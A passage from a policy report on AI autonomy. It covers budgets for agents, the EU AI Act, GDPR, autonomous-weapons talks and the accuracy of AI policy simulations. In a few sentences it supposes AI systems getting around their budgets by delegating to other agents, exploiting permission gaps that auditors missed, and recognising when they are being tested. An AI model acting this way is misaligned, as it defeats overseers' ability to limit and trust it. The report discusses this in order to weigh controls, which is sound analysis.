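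Budgets work best for things that people can count, such as money, messages and computing time. Loss of privacy and a ministry's growing dependence on a single system are much harder to budget for. An agent at level A4 could also get around its budget by handing work to other agents, unless what those agents use counts against its budget too. A thousand agents from different companies could each stay within their limits and still cause a crash by selling the same shares at once. To prevent that, someone has to watch the market as a whole, as stock exchanges do with circuit breakers.

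### What the law requires in late 2026

European law contains the clearest general rules on how much an AI system may do alone. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The category includes software used in hiring, credit scoring and border control. Because it depends mainly on what a system is for, it can include a system that only makes recommendations and exclude an agent that acts alone. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

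Article 14 mostly requires supervision and does not limit autonomy. Nobody has to approve each decision, as long as a person can monitor the system and intervene. A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm such an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration and border authorities if it considers the check disproportionate.

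Article 14 will take effect on 2 December 2027 for most of the listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The original date for the first group was 2 August 2026, and the law that postponed it came into force only six days earlier, on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. One reason for the delay was that standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies need. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one standard published by then, on quality management.

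The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, comes closer to limiting autonomy. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

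A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. SCHUFA's software only produced a number, so it was a tool in Karnofsky's sense, but the court considered how much that number determined the lender's decision.

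Narayanan and Kapoor object to laws that classify decisions as either fully automated or not. Suppose a bank audits its lending software every month, monitors it for unusual patterns and sends the hardest 5% of applications to an employee. The other 95% are still fully automated, so under such a law the bank could face the same obligations for them as a bank with no oversight. It would have less reason to invest in better oversight. Lawmakers could avoid this by giving credit for audits and monitoring, but a regulator would find those harder to check than whether a person made the decision.

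States have so far agreed only to draft a text on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, the 128 states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to discuss weapons that can select and attack targets without a human decision. Before the meeting, the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer had proposed completing a draft treaty by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

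Member states at the UN talks on autonomous weapons did not agree on a treaty mandate. They agreed instead to draw up an instrument by consensus that may not be legally binding, according to a summary of the Guardian's reporting in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from both the United States and Russia. The decision neither limits autonomy nor requires supervision. The eventual text could do either, but any member state can block it, so it is unlikely to be stricter than the most reluctant military powers will accept.

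### The case for a firmer line

Supporters of a firmer line doubt that these controls would hold against much more capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident in the controls partly because they think AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their essay, rejects this view and disputes that control is enough if the AI's aims are wrong. A sufficiently capable system might find gaps in its permissions that auditors had missed. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a system has to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusts it with more. This is a reasonable safeguard against incompetence, but a weaker one against models that can tell when someone is testing them.

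Limits that people can adjust may also loosen over time. A company that starts by requiring five approvals per job may drop one after a year without accidents, then another when a competitor does. Each change might look sensible, but the agent could end up free to act without approval even though nobody had decided that it should. A fixed prohibition is easier to defend because any exception is visible. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues therefore oppose developing fully autonomous agents, and Anthony Aguirre would add strict liability and licensing for the most dangerous combinations of abilities.

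Narayanan and Kapoor reply that restricting who can build powerful AI would concentrate it in a few companies, so that a flaw in one widely used model could affect everyone who relied on it. They also expect enforcement to become harder as training gets cheaper. These are good objections to Aguirre's caps on computing power, but they don't apply to a rule about which actions an AI system may carry out alone. A legislature could, for example, let anyone build an agent but require a person to approve every decision to end a patient's treatment or cut off a family's benefits. The AI Act's two-person rule for identifications already works this way. Such a rule covers only the actions that lawmakers think to list, so agents would still need budgets and monitoring for everything else.

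The argument for a fixed line is strongest for weapons, because nobody can reverse a killing. Partway through the Geneva conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Narayanan and Kapoor argue for flexible control, but they explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so their argument does not apply to such a treaty.

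## How AI can simulate the trade-offs of a policy

When people keep a decision for themselves, policy simulation gives them an estimate of what each option would do. Governments used computers for this long before language models existed, and much of the work is still ordinary arithmetic. AI adds new ways to predict how people will respond to a policy, and it can search through far more policies than officials could draw up by hand.

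### From options to a table

Take a city that wants fewer old, polluting vehicles on its roads. All the numbers in this example are invented. A simulation of the city's choices has six steps:

1. State the options. The city is weighing a strict ban on old vehicles against a ban that exempts most low-income owners. Both need exact definitions of "old" and "low-income" before a program can work out whom they affect.
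2. Choose the outcomes to measure. The city picks travel time saved, deaths avoided and the cost to low-income owners.
3. Model how people respond. Some owners will buy a newer car, some will take the bus and some will stop making the trip. The effects on traffic and pollution depend on how many do each.
4. Compute results by group. The strict ban costs 30,000 low-income owners £1,000 each, or £30m in total. With the exemption, 5,000 of them still pay, which comes to £5m. An average over all residents would hide this difference.
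5. Express uncertainty, usually by running the model many times with different assumptions and reporting the range of results.
6. Show which options are beaten on every outcome, so that the city can drop them.

Ranges can mislead if the analyst works them out separately for each option. Suppose the central estimates are 20 deaths avoided under the strict ban and 14 under the ban with exemptions, but pollution might do anywhere from half to one and a half times as much harm as the model assumes. The strict ban avoids more deaths in every run, because pollution is equally harmful under both bans. But the separate ranges, 10 to 30 and 7 to 21, overlap, which makes it look as if either ban could avoid more. Analysts should therefore compare the options within each run. Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, do this in a simulation of the US economy by keeping the starting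 point, behavioural rules and random numbers the same for a policy and its baseline.

One option beats another if it is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one. Suppose the city also considered a ban that applies only on weekdays, and the model estimated that it would save £35m of travel time, avoid 12 deaths and cost low-income owners £8m. The ban with an income exemption would save £40m of travel time, avoid 14 deaths and cost those owners £5m. It is better on all three outcomes, so the city can drop the weekday ban however much it values an hour or a life. But this depends on which outcomes the city counts. If it also counted the cost of administration, the weekday ban might be worth considering again, because it doesn't require officials to check incomes.

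That leaves two options:

| Outcome (invented numbers) | Strict ban | Ban exempting most low-income owners |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time saved | £60m | £40m |
| Deaths avoided | 20 | 14 |
| Cost to low-income owners | £30m (30,000 at £1,000 each) | £5m (5,000 at £1,000 each) |

Neither ban wins on every outcome, so the choice depends on how much weight the city gives each one.

### Four ways to model how people respond

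Tax-benefit microsimulation starts from records of real households and applies the tax and benefit rules to each one, before and after a reform. Each record stands for many similar households, so if a reform costs a household £200 a year and its record represents 500 households, that record adds £100,000 to the total annual cost to households. EUROMOD does this for the countries of the European Union. *policyengine* (Ahmadi, Ghenis and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer open-source program, PolicyEngine. HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, is exploring whether to use PolicyEngine more widely alongside its own models, mainly because it can improve the household survey data that such models often rely on.

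The method needs detailed records, which are hard to get. The Tax Policy Center, a US research group, built its latest database from 207,696 tax returns for 2015. It first had to adjust them because the public version omits some information to protect taxpayers' privacy.

Microsimulation works best for estimating how the rules themselves affect people's incomes. In its basic form it assumes that people don't change their behaviour, so the analyst has to add any response. Analysts often do this with an elasticity, here the percentage by which people's income changes when the share they keep after tax changes by 1%. Suppose a group earns £1bn and its tax rate rises from 40% to 46%. The share it keeps falls from 60% to 54%, a drop of a tenth. With an elasticity of 0.3, its income falls by 3%, to £970m. The government then collects about £446m instead of the £460m it would get if nobody responded,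 so it loses nearly a quarter of the £60m in extra revenue it would otherwise have gained. Microsimulation is also of little use for studying traffic or pollution, which depend on how people affect one another.

An agent-based model handles such interactions by creating an artificial population and giving each simulated person written rules. A car owner might follow the rule "replace the car if a year of fines would cost more than the payments on a newer one". Because the simulated people share roads, a traffic jam can form even though no rule mentions traffic jams. But the modeller has to know the rules well enough to write them, and the simulated people respond to a new policy only in ways the modeller foresaw. As Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep mechanism design*, a review of AI methods for designing social and economic rules, the results are valid only to the extent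 that the model is plausible and fits the data well.

A language model can replace the written rules by playing each simulated person. Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, tried this on Covid restrictions in the United Arab Emirates. They wrote ten personas with attributes such as occupation, nationality and attitude to risk. For each date, they gave the language model each persona and the strictness of the restrictions from 0 to 100. They asked for the probability that the person would go to work, visit shops, use public transport and so on, and averaged the ten answers. For each activity, they then fitted a straight line, y = αp + β, to predict the change in activity recorded in Google's location data (y) from the average probability (p).

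Koaik and colleagues simulated other policies by changing the strictness level. On a day in April 2020, 93% of the simulated population stayed at home at the actual level of 90. This fell to 73% at a level of 60 and rose only to 95% at 100. They present these figures as a check that the responses are plausible rather than as estimates of cause and effect. The method depends heavily on past data, since the average error roughly tripled without the lines fitted to that data. It also did worse than a statistical model on routine activities such as buying groceries.

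Personas can draw on much richer data. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents* (Xia, Horian and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of 1,068 Dutch tenants about energy-saving renovations. Each simulated tenant had one profile of hoped-for benefits and another of worries, such as higher rent or having to move out during the work. This gave more accurate answers than using only age, household type and similar facts.

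Xia and colleagues also cite earlier research in which language models matched people's average answers, but the models' answers varied too little and gave different results when the prompt changed. Too little variation is a serious fault when a government wants results by group. If 70% of tenants would welcome a renovation and 30% would refuse it, a simulation in which every tenant is mildly in favour may get the average right but miss every refusal.

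The simplest method is to ask one model, which may be a statistical program or a language model, directly how many deaths the strict ban would avoid. This method needs no artificial population, but it may give officials no intermediate steps to check, and the model's forecasts for separate groups may not add up to its forecast for the whole city. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI would answer such questions too, but officials could examine the statements from its Explainer.

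Any method fitted to past behaviour also faces the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. People adapt when a policy changes, so a pattern that held under the old policy may not hold under the new one. A direct forecast is especially vulnerable because it does not separately model how people make decisions. Mi and colleagues try to reduce the problem by combining methods. Their program learns from a US survey how households adjust their spending and working hours, and it uses standard economic equations to represent firms, banks and the government.

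### The AI Economist

Another answer to the Lucas critique is to let the simulated people learn how to respond to each policy. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) did this with reinforcement learning in *The AI Economist*, and trained the simulated government the same way.

The main simulation contains four or ten workers on a map. They gather wood and stone, trade them, and earn coins by building houses, with some workers earning much more per house than others. A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, a planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the program later shares the revenue equally among the workers.

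Learning takes place at two levels. At the inner level, each worker learns to maximise its utility,

u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L,

where C is the worker's coins, L is the labour it has done and η controls how quickly extra coins lose their value. At the outer level, the planner learns to set the taxes that produce the highest social welfare. Zheng and colleagues tried two measures of welfare. One multiplied equality by productivity, and the other averaged the workers' utilities with more weight on those who earned less.

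The workers and the planner each keep changing the problem that the other has to solve. Early in training the workers are incompetent, and high taxes can teach them that work is never worthwhile. If they stop working, the planner learns nothing useful about taxation. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in the cost of labour first and taxes later. They also exposed the workers to random tax rates before the planner began to optimise.

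The researchers compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez for the best tax rate on an extra pound of income. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, give it as

T′(z) = (1 − G)/(1 − G + a·e).

Here z is a person's income and e is the elasticity. G is the value society places on an extra pound for people who earn more than z, relative to its value for the average person. The number a is high when few people earn much more than z. If G = 0.5, a = 2 and e = 0.25, the best rate is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5), or 50%. If people respond more strongly, so that e = 1, the best rate falls to 20%.

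Zheng and colleagues first tested the planner in a much simpler economy that fits Saez's assumptions. Each worker decides once how much to work, and nobody's decision affects anyone else. The planner set nearly the same tax rates as Saez's formula, which is good evidence that two-level learning can find the right answer where economists already know it.

In the larger simulation, the planner did better than the formula. With four workers, it raised the average-utility measure by 8% and equality times productivity by 12%. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The comparison was fair to the formula because Zheng and colleagues searched for the elasticity at which it performed best, which was about 3. The usual statistical method gave 0.87.

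Trade between the workers explains much of the mismatch, because Saez's formula assumes that people's responses don't affect one another. When the planner raised the tax on high incomes, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and so did the incomes of the poorer workers who sold these materials, although the higher rate did not apply to them. The workers also learned to lower their tax bills by earning more in some years and less in others, a tactic that nobody had programmed.

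The best-performing tax schedules would be hard to defend in a parliament. In the four-worker economy, the planner set the highest rates on middle incomes and lower rates on the brackets just above and below. Zheng and colleagues say the simulations are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the schedules.

The ranking of the other taxes depended on the measure of welfare. Saez's rates always beat a version of the US federal schedule on average utility, but often lost to it on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the results also depend on the simulation leaving out some responses. For example, real taxpayers sometimes hide income from the tax authority, but the simulated workers could not. Zheng and colleagues say their conclusions are not meant for the real world.

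### When the simulator picks the policy

The AI Economist searches for the best policy instead of only displaying options. Its planner needs a single number to maximise, so its designers have to combine all the outcomes into one score before the search begins. The user then receives the policy with the highest score. This is still tool AI if a person decides whether to adopt the policy, but much of the choice has already been made by then. Karnofsky's tool, by contrast, would also show other good actions and their probable effects.

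Later work mostly kept this approach. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) applied the AI Economist to Covid. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, it combined a model of infection with a model of the economy, and the planner found a policy that it predicted would minimise deaths without too much unemployment. The 2021 paper describes the work as a proof of concept and does not endorse its policies for actual use.

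Karten and colleagues replaced the neural networks with language models. Up to 100 simulated workers, based on US census data, decide how much to work, and another language model, the planner, proposes tax rates. The paper's abstract reports higher welfare under the planner's rates than under Saez's, but in the detailed results a retuned version of Saez's rates did better. With the seven US tax brackets, the planner's rates raised welfare by 93% over the actual US schedule, compared with 114% for the retuned rates. The retuning started from the planner's solution, so the planner was useful for finding a good starting point.

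Mi and colleagues' results show how judging a policy by a single score can hide its trade-offs. In their system, a language model proposes several tax policies, runs each through a simulated economy and picks one. They compared its picks with those the same model made without the simulator. When the goal was a larger economy, the model with the simulator picked lower taxes, and simulated GDP in 2025 was 8.9% higher than without it. When the goal was social welfare, it picked higher and more progressive taxes. Welfare was 34% higher in the final year, but GDP was 11% lower and people worked 12% fewer hours. A minister who saw only the policy recommended for one goal would not know what the other goal would have produced.

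Searching for the highest score also tends to favour policies that the simulator overrates. Suppose a program compares 1,000 equally good tax schedules, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1%. The schedule that looks best will typically appear about 3% better than average. Gaps in the simulator have a similar effect. If simulated taxpayers cannot hide income, the search will tend to favour high rates that real taxpayers would avoid paying.

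Analysts can use the same software and leave more of the choice to people. They could run the search once for each of several goals, remove any schedule that another beats on every outcome, and show ministers the rest. They could then retest the remaining schedules under different assumptions to see which results hold.

Some systems also adjust a policy as the simulation runs. *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) simulates up to 1,000 social-media users. A program tries different settings for what the platform recommends, measures the effect on a goal such as contact between people with opposing views, and updates the settings. The program is meant for testing policies before release, but it would be an agent if a company let it update the settings on a live platform without anyone's approval.

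Formulas can adjust a policy automatically, and anyone can read them to see why a setting changed. In *Separating Diagnosis from Control*, Zhong, Su and Witbrock (2026) simulated a care home with 30 lonely residents who followed written rules. Every seven days, a language model assessed the residents most at risk, and short formulas then changed the policy. For example, if the average priority for home visits rose above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, a formula raised the probability of a visit by 0.05, up to a limit of 0.5. Loneliness was 11.7% lower at the end than when the language model chose the settings itself, because the formulas made small, steady changes while the language model's settings went back and forth. The test was small, with one fairly weak model and four runs per method.

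### Planning an evacuation with 13,000 simulated persons

The strongest example of a simulation that changed what people did comes from emergency planning, a less ambitious kind of policy. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months spent with a university's emergency preparedness team. The team had not routinely used simulations and made no promise to act on the results.

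The first version simulated 100 students spreading news and rumours online during a lockdown. The team thought the subject was important but doubted the results, because nobody could compare them with what students say in private groups. The researchers and the team then chose to simulate the evacuation of the graduation ceremony, which they could watch every year.

When the researchers watched the real ceremony in May 2025, they saw that their simulation, which by then had 3,000 simulated people, was missing families. More than half of the people in the stadium were relatives or friends, and the worst crowding formed near their seats as students went to find them. The researchers added families and increased the simulated population to about 13,000, the size of the actual event.

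The final version combines two of the methods described earlier. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generates each simulated person's intended destination and messages to friends and family, based on official announcements, the nearby crowd and needs such as a wheelchair ramp. Written rules then move people through the aisles and keep them from colliding. When the team saw a simulation of an ordinary departure, it took about 20 minutes, as they were used to. One member said this gave them "some baseline trust" for emergencies they had never seen.

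They then compared several plans for severe weather and a bomb threat, measuring how long it took 80% of the simulated crowd to leave. Moving the volunteer coordinators made little difference, although the team had expected their positions to matter. Opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time by 23% in severe weather, because the exit was close to where students and families got in each other's way. It also helped in the bomb scenario, except when the bomb was near that exit. When a team member suggested another exit behind the stage, the researchers simulated it and found it less effective, so the team dropped the idea.

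The simulation affected practice in several ways:

- The team used recordings of it to train volunteers before the 2025 ceremony, so that they could see where crowds were likely to form.
- Coordinators now learn to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones when a threat is confined to one place.
- The team adopted separate evacuation procedures for different types of emergency.
- The northwest exit went to a formal feasibility review, as the university requires for changes to its buildings.

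The program only displayed results, and people decided what to do with them and could reject a result for reasons outside the simulation. In a bomb threat, for instance, the local police take command, so the team cannot carry out every change it might want.

Li and colleagues had conditions that many governments lack. The ceremony happens every year, its outcomes are visible within minutes, and the team had the authority to change most of the procedures. They think there is less scope for using simulations this directly in long-term climate policy or national security. Even at the stadium, they could check the simulation only against people leaving calmly, because no emergency occurred, and they did not test whether the new procedures would get a frightened crowd out faster.

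## How accurate the simulations are

To test a simulation's accuracy, researchers need a case where they know the right answer. For policies, the best answers usually come from randomised trials, which use a lottery to decide who takes part in a programme. The lottery makes participants and non-participants alike on average, so the later difference between them is a good estimate of the treatment effect, the difference the programme made. Researchers have recently tested three kinds of AI estimate: direct forecasts of the effect, statistical estimates built from the records of people who did not take part, and estimates from language models that imitate individual people.

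### Forecasting an average effect

Economists often publish the design of a trial before they know its results. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models such designs and asked them to forecast the treatment effects. The trials covered subjects as different as AI tutoring, job search and HIV medication. The models had no internet access, and Vivalt used only papers that came out after each model's training data ended.

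The main sample contained 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could be tested fairly on 862 of them, from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 if the forecast had simply been the average effect in the other papers. A standard deviation measures how far individuals typically lie from the average.

Suppose annual earnings in a town have a standard deviation of $20,000. An error of 0.053 standard deviations, which half of the forecasts exceeded, would then be $1,060. If a training programme raises earnings by $2,000 a year, a forecast with that error would be either $940 or $3,060. A council that needed a gain of $1,500 to justify the cost would wrongly reject the programme if the forecast were $940. The mean error of 0.098 standard deviations would be $1,960, almost as large as the effect itself.

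Most effects in economics are small, so a forecaster who always predicts no effect will often be nearly right. Vivalt therefore also compared mean squared errors, which penalise large misses heavily. The error was 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.035 for the average of the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting zero. After taking square roots, the model's typical error is about a quarter smaller than that of always predicting zero. Part of the remaining error comes from chance variation in the trials' own results.

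An official would probably look up earlier studies of the same kind of programme instead of using either of these simple rules. Vivalt tried this on an older collection of development studies, predicting each result from the others on the same programme and outcome. GPT-6 Astra's errors on the new papers were smaller than Vivalt's, but after an adjustment for effect sizes in the two collections, the difference could have been due to chance.

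The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Each model produced ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models they did so between 75% and 83% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so users can tell from the range when to trust a forecast less.

These results may overstate the models' accuracy. Vivalt started with 14,103 questions, but most had no single published result to match. The trials that remained had detailed public designs, and the models generally did better when the design description was longer. A ministry with only a two-line description of an idea should expect larger errors.

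Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, used GPT-4 to forecast average effects in 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects in total. GPT-4 simulated how such samples would answer under each condition, and the difference between the average simulated answers served as the forecast. These forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people, even for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. In a separate set of 15 "megastudies" with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

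GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of effects, by a factor of about two according to the economist Steve Bickley. Forecasts can have this error and still correlate perfectly with the real effects. For example, the correlation is perfect if three messages raise support for a new tax by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6. But a government that needs a gain of at least 3 points would wrongly accept the second message. Halving every forecast would solve the problem only if the model overestimates effects by the same factor on the new question.

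### Estimating earnings without a programme

Researchers can also estimate a programme's effect from people who have already taken part, by predicting what they would have earned without it and subtracting this from what they actually earned. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) does this for job training in the United States. Its "digital twins" are predictions of earnings, made by decision trees rather than language models. The trees split people into groups by past earnings, industry, age, neighbourhood and so on. The researchers fitted them to tax records of people who had not taken the training, drawn from data on 327 million adults.

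Suppose a trainee earns $34,000 three years after enrolling, and the trees predict $25,000 for a similar person who did not enrol. The estimated gain is $9,000, and the computer program averages such gains over all trainees. It then checks the trees on non-participants who closely resemble the trainees. If the trees underestimate their earnings by $500, the program subtracts $500 from the estimated gain.

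Chetty and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of 37 randomised trials and found a correlation of 0.93. One trial covered Year Up United, which gives disadvantaged young adults a year of classes and work experience. The measured gain was $9,627 a year, and the digital-twin estimate was $10,116. Across all the trials, the method's typical error was $2,073, slightly less than the trials' own $2,126. Trials are unbiased but usually small, so chance affects their results more.

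The margin of error for a new estimate is 1.96 × $2,073, or about $4,063. For Year Up United, this gives a range of roughly $6,100 to $14,200, which is enough to show that the programme works. For a Los Angeles scheme that gave subsidised jobs to welfare recipients, the estimate was $1,913 and the range was about −$2,200 to $6,000. The trial found a gain of $2,004, very close to the estimate, but an official without the trial result could not have known whether the scheme helped.

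Older statistical methods had about two and a half times as much bias on the same 37 trials. Reducing the bias required both long work histories and models flexible enough to use them. Some bias remains because tax records do not measure people's motivation. Chetty and colleagues also cite a study of Facebook advertising in which a similar method was badly biased because the researchers lacked the data that determined who saw each ad.

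The method can nevertheless be more useful than an old trial. The estimated gain from Year Up United rose from $5,198 for people who enrolled in 2007 to $12,000 for those who enrolled in 2017, and varied between cities. But the method can estimate a programme's effect only after people have been through it, and the margin of error applies only to training schemes similar to those in the 37 trials.

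### Imitating individuals

A digital twin can also be a language model that answers questions as a particular person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built such twins by giving a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, finances, reasoning and other topics. They then asked the participants and their twins new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a certain article. The average correlation between the participants' answers and their twins' was only 0.20.

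On another measure, where 1 means that a twin always gives the same answer as its human counterpart, the twins scored 0.748. But random answers scored 0.629, and the same model scored 0.734 with no personal information and 0.746 with just fourteen basic facts about each person, such as age, sex and political party. The twins' average answers also missed the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues equate to the error from surveying about ten people.

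An earlier study of digital twins reported a much higher correlation, but it compared each person with their twin across many questions. A twin can do well on that measure just by answering the way most people do. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and checked whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses twins from the same survey to examine averages and individuals separately in 12 well-known psychology experiments. The table shows four of the experiments, with effects in standard deviations. The last column gives the correlation between people and their twins within the same experimental condition.

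| What the experiment tests | Effect on people | Effect on twins | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether describing the same choice differently changes the answer (framing) | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| Whether an irrelevant number shifts an estimate (anchoring) | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 |
| Whether money already spent affects a decision (sunk cost) | −0.62 | 0.91 | 0.000 |
| Whether stating a benefit as a proportion makes it more attractive (proportion dominance) | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 |

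The twins reproduced the framing effect well, but they barely predicted who would answer higher or lower than others who saw the same description. Across the experiments, the median correlation was 0.028. The average effects were also unreliable, with the right direction in only seven of the 12 experiments.

### Why averages are easier

Averages are easier to predict because a person's answer has two parts, the average for everyone in the same situation and the person's own departure from it. Only the averages matter for a treatment effect. A language model may predict these well because its training data contain a lot about how people generally behave. It has much less information about what makes one person differ from the rest, even after 500 answers from that person. Wang and colleagues point out that shuffling the twins' answers among the people in each condition would leave the average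 effect and the spread of answers unchanged, even though the answers would no longer match the right people.

A forecaster who knows little about individuals should guess close to the average for each of them, so the guesses vary less than the real answers. If the correlation between the best guesses and the real answers is 0.2, the standard deviation of the guesses should be a fifth of that of the answers. Suppose a benefit cut costs people £50 a month on average, with a standard deviation of £40. If losses follow a bell curve, about 11% of people lose more than £100 a month. A simulation with the same average but a standard deviation of £8 would show almost nobody losing that much, and would therefore miss the people a minister most needs to know about.

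Simulating more people reduces only errors that are independent of one another. If each answer is off by 30 points at random, the average of 1,000 answers is typically off by about 1 point. But if the model makes every answer 20 points too high, the average is also 20 points too high, however many people it simulates.

*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) found large shared errors with a newer model, GPT-5.4. It used two experiments from the study by Peng and colleagues, on organ donation and green energy, which compared asking people to opt in with asking them to opt out. In the real data, the difference was about 4 percentage points for organ donation, which could have been chance, and 25 points for green energy. When the researchers combined each person's real answer with GPT-5.4's prediction of that person's answer to the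 other wording, the differences became −28 and −20 points. Real answers supplied about half of each estimate, so the model's own predictions must have differed by roughly −60 points in both experiments.

### Playing the groups affected by a law

Governments may also want to know how companies, campaign groups and other organisations will respond to a policy. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyCast, a test built from 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. In the test, language models predict whether a bill will pass, whom it will affect, and whether each affected group will benefit or be harmed.

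Le and colleagues asked models to make predictions about 34 kinds of organisation, such as chipmakers and leading AI laboratories, using either a single request covering all of them or separate requests in which the model played each one. With the single request, all three models tested more accurately predicted both who would be affected and who would gain or lose. Letting the simulated organisations talk to one another did not consistently improve the predictions.

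The conversations could also be misleading. In a replay of 121 proposals that simulated organisations had accepted, the organisations adopted the proposed action 36% of the time after hearing a partner's full argument, and 6% of the time without it. But when the action simply appeared in a list of options, they adopted it 41% of the time. An official reading the original conversations might have concluded that the arguments were persuasive, when mentioning the option was enough.

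The best results came from a small model that Le and colleagues trained further on earlier policies. With groups sorted into 12 broad categories, it scored 0.85 out of 1 on judging whether a policy would bring benefit or harm, but only 0.62 on identifying who would be affected. This weakness matters because a table of trade-offs cannot show the losses of a group the simulation left out.

A language model working from the text of 99 bills predicted whether they would pass less accurately than a simple rule did. The model scored 0.80 on average across the bills that passed and those that failed, while a rule that considered only whether a bill was before the US Congress scored 0.86. When the model also received a record of earlier events, it scored 0.89, slightly better than the rule.

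Most of PolicyCast's answers on who gains and loses come from researchers' or experts' judgements, not from measured effects. A high score therefore shows that a model predicts informed opinion, which may be wrong. Two people who labelled the same 90 cases agreed on 72% of them. The models tested were well behind the best models of late 2026, so newer ones may score higher.

### What the tests leave out

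A simulation's accuracy on familiar cases is weak evidence that it will be accurate for a policy without precedent. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, tested models that predict behaviour from written descriptions of experimental tasks. Under new conditions, the predictions could be wildly wrong and sometimes reversed the true relationship. Researchers usually check a model by testing it on data they have set aside, but this missed the problem because those data come from the same conditions as the rest. For example, a model fitted to fuel taxes between 50p and 60p a litre might do very well on unseen months at 55p and still be useless for predicting the effects of a £2 tax.

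Accuracy can also depend on the country. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* cites earlier research in which language models usually predicted opinions best in Western, English-speaking and richer countries. Most of the tests of simulated people described here used Americans, so their results may overstate how accurate the simulations would be elsewhere.

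Trials also miss many effects on the wider economy. Suppose 40 of 50 trainees find jobs, compared with 20 of 50 similar people who received no training. The estimated effect is 20 extra jobs. But if the trainees filled vacancies that other people would otherwise have taken, total employment may not have changed. Chetty and colleagues assume that training one person does not affect anyone else's earnings. This is reasonable for a small programme, but less so if a government trains a million people for the same occupation.

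The Lucas critique is a deeper problem, because people's responses to a policy depend on what they expect the government to do next. Suppose households spread any windfall evenly over the next 40 years. A one-off tax rebate of £1,000 would then raise their spending by £25 a year, while a permanent annual rebate of £1,000 would raise it by about £1,000 a year. A model fitted only to one-off rebates would predict a rise of just £25 in the first year of the permanent one. Real households spend more of a windfall straight away, but the error would still be large.

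Randomised trials avoid only part of this problem. They record how people really respond, but participants usually know that a trial is small and temporary. Someone who receives a cash benefit for two years is less likely to leave a job than someone who expects it for life. An AI could therefore forecast a trial's results perfectly and still be wrong about the effects of a permanent law.

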